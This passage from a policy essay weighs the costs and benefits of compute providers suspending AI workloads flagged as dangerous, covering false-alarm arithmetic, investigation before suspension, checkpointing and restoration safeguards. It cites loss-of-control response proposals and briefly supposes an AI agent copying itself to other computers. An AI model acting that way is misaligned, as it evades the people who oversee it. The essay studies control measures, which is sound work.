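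Suppose a wrongful suspension costs society $50,000 on average. The break-even point is then about $5 million. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its economic damage threshold at $100 million. If each dangerous workload would do that much damage, suspending all the flagged workloads would cost $50 million and prevent nearly $1 billion in damage. Society's threshold for suspension, V / (V + H), would be only 0.05 percent. People who worry about catastrophes can therefore accept every number in the table and still want providers to act on weak evidence.

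Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, defends much more drastic action. He proposes a scale of responses to an AI system that is working against human control, from isolating the system to shutting down electricity supplies. At the top of the scale, he would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. But his framework does not cover how to detect such a system and verify that it is out of control. An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 falls far short of verification, so his argument does not justify taking drastic measures because of one such alarm.

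The argument from catastrophe would also justify suspending all million workloads under the same formula, without using a detector, if each dangerous one would cause more than $5 billion in damage. Almost nobody would accept that, partly because suspending a million workloads at once would cost the economy more than $50,000 each. A large enough estimate of H can justify any suspension, so it is worth asking where the estimate came from.

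The calculation so far has also assumed that the provider must either suspend a flagged workload or leave it alone. Usually it can investigate first. Suppose that a reliable check costs $500, and that h is the chance that a dangerous workload will do its $100 million of damage before the check is finished. With a 1 percent chance that the workload is dangerous, checking first costs an average of

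500 + 0.01 × h × 100,000,000 = 500 + 1,000,000h dollars,

while suspending outright costs 0.99 × 50,000, or $49,500. Checking first is cheaper as long as h is below about 5 percent. The dollar figures are invented, but the result suggests that the case for suspending on weak evidence depends on speed as well as on the size of the catastrophe. A training run that will take another month leaves time for a telephone call. An agent that is already copying itself to other computers may not.

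### What stopping costs

Some losses may be far larger than the $50,000 average. Suppose that one of the 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts runs a service used by millions, and that suspending it costs $50 million. That account alone would double the total cost of the false alarms. The provider could avoid half the damage by phoning that customer first.

Some systems are also dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez compares them to chemical plants, where cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak that the operator was trying to prevent. When an American court halts such a plant because workers are in imminent danger, the law requires the court to allow time for a "safe and orderly" shutdown. An AI system that controls industrial equipment could need the same care, but a provider that cannot see inside the workload may not know it controls equipment.

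False alarms can make people less willing to act on later warnings. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that they reduce trust in a warning system and can lead staff to ignore real alerts. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites a study in which a tool for assessing defendants before trial had almost no effect on how many were detained. One possible explanation, which the paper suggests, is that judges realized how little information a "high-risk" label gave them.

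Institutions may also make a stop harder to use. Perez recounts that transit officials in Washington avoided drawing attention to the emergency buttons on escalators because they feared pranks. They ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

If wrongful suspensions made providers even slightly less willing to act on alarms, the resulting harm could outweigh the direct harm. In the example, the 1,000 wrongful suspensions cost $50 million. If complaints about them led providers to ignore one in ten correct alarms the following year, providers would let through about one more dangerous workload, at a cost of $100 million. Customers who no longer trusted their provider might also move to a country with less oversight, a risk that Heim and colleagues raise about compute regulation in general. People who want providers to be able to stop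 a catastrophe therefore also have reason to keep wrongful suspensions rare.

### Which safeguards the evidence supports

None of the evidence for the following safeguards comes from a trial on AI workloads.

| Safeguard | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Charging providers for wrongful suspensions, with outside review | Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment | Tested, but only on students judging mazes |
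| Penalties for bad notices | Rules already in force under the DSA | In use, effect unknown |
| An independent second check | The base-rate calculation | Inferred |
| Narrower or graduated measures | Providers' existing technical abilities | Feasible, effect inferred |
| Saving a job's progress before stopping it | The cost of repeating lost work | Inferred |
| Tested restoration | The Railway and UniSuper outages | Supported by cases, not by experiments |

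The experiment is the strongest evidence, but it introduced a charge for wrongful takedowns together with a reviewer who never made a mistake, so it supports the combination and doesn't show how well either would work alone. A real reviewer of suspended workloads would also have to answer within hours, far faster than Europe's dispute bodies, and be able to examine confidential evidence.

Outside review could also come before a suspension. Van Hoboken and Keller describe laws that leave disputed questions to courts or public authorities but expect platforms to act on their own against unmistakable material, such as images of child sexual abuse. By analogy, a provider could act alone when a customer lacks a required license, but would need an authority's decision when the dispute is about whether a model is dangerous. Perez proposes a time limit for such orders. There is a precedent in the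 U.S. Clean Air Act, which limits some emergency orders to 60 days, although that would be far too long for an online service.

There is less evidence for penalizing bad notices. Platforms seldom use the DSA's rule, and no available study shows whether it deters false complaints. Even an effective penalty would not have prevented most of the known cloud suspensions, because they began with the provider's own software. Penalties would matter more if a law invited competitors or members of the public to report dangerous workloads.

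Judging providers on their overall performance would also ease the pressure on them. Van Hoboken and Keller compare this approach to food safety rules that allow a tiny amount of contamination because demanding perfection would cost too much. A provider with a sound system would not be penalized for missing one dangerous workload, so L would be lower in each doubtful case. Germany's NetzDG worked partly this way, and the large networks rejected most complaints. That fits the theory, although many of those complaints may have been unfounded. The approach would suit ordinary violations better than catastrophic ones, where a single miss could be intolerable.

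Narrower measures should reduce the harm from each mistake. Many takedown laws place liability on the company that can act most precisely, such as a website that can delete one comment, and protect the internet provider that could only block the whole site. Under the same principle, an application's developer or a model's host would be responsible before the compute provider. When the provider has to act, it could slow the customer's access, reduce the number of machines or turn off one workload, all of which Heim and colleagues suggest. But the provider also loses less when it uses a gentler measure, so it may act more often and on weaker evidence. Regulators would therefore need to count slowdowns as well as suspensions.

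The harm a suspension does to a training job depends largely on how recently the job saved its progress. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each. If the job saves once a day, a sudden stop destroys 12 hours of work on average, worth $240,000. If it saves every hour, the average loss is $10,000. If the provider lets the job save before pausing it, no work is lost, although the customer still loses time. Saving progress does not help people who are waiting for an AI service to answer them. They need a substitute, such as the older model that handled the requests Fable's safeguards had blocked.

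Reducing the cost of a pause also lowers the threshold for pausing. If a short pause costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, the provider in the earlier calculation should pause a flagged workload during the check whenever h is above about 0.5 percent. Saving progress could therefore lead to more interruptions but less total harm from them.

A pause does little harm only if the service comes back quickly. Railway took hours to recover after its suspension ended, and UniSuper had to rely on an outside backup. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. Gruetzemacher wants automatic cutoffs that reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. He expects officials to order a necessary shutdown more readily if they know the damage will be manageable. Of these safeguards, restoration is the easiest for providers to test now.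 They could suspend a copy of a volunteer customer's service and time its return.
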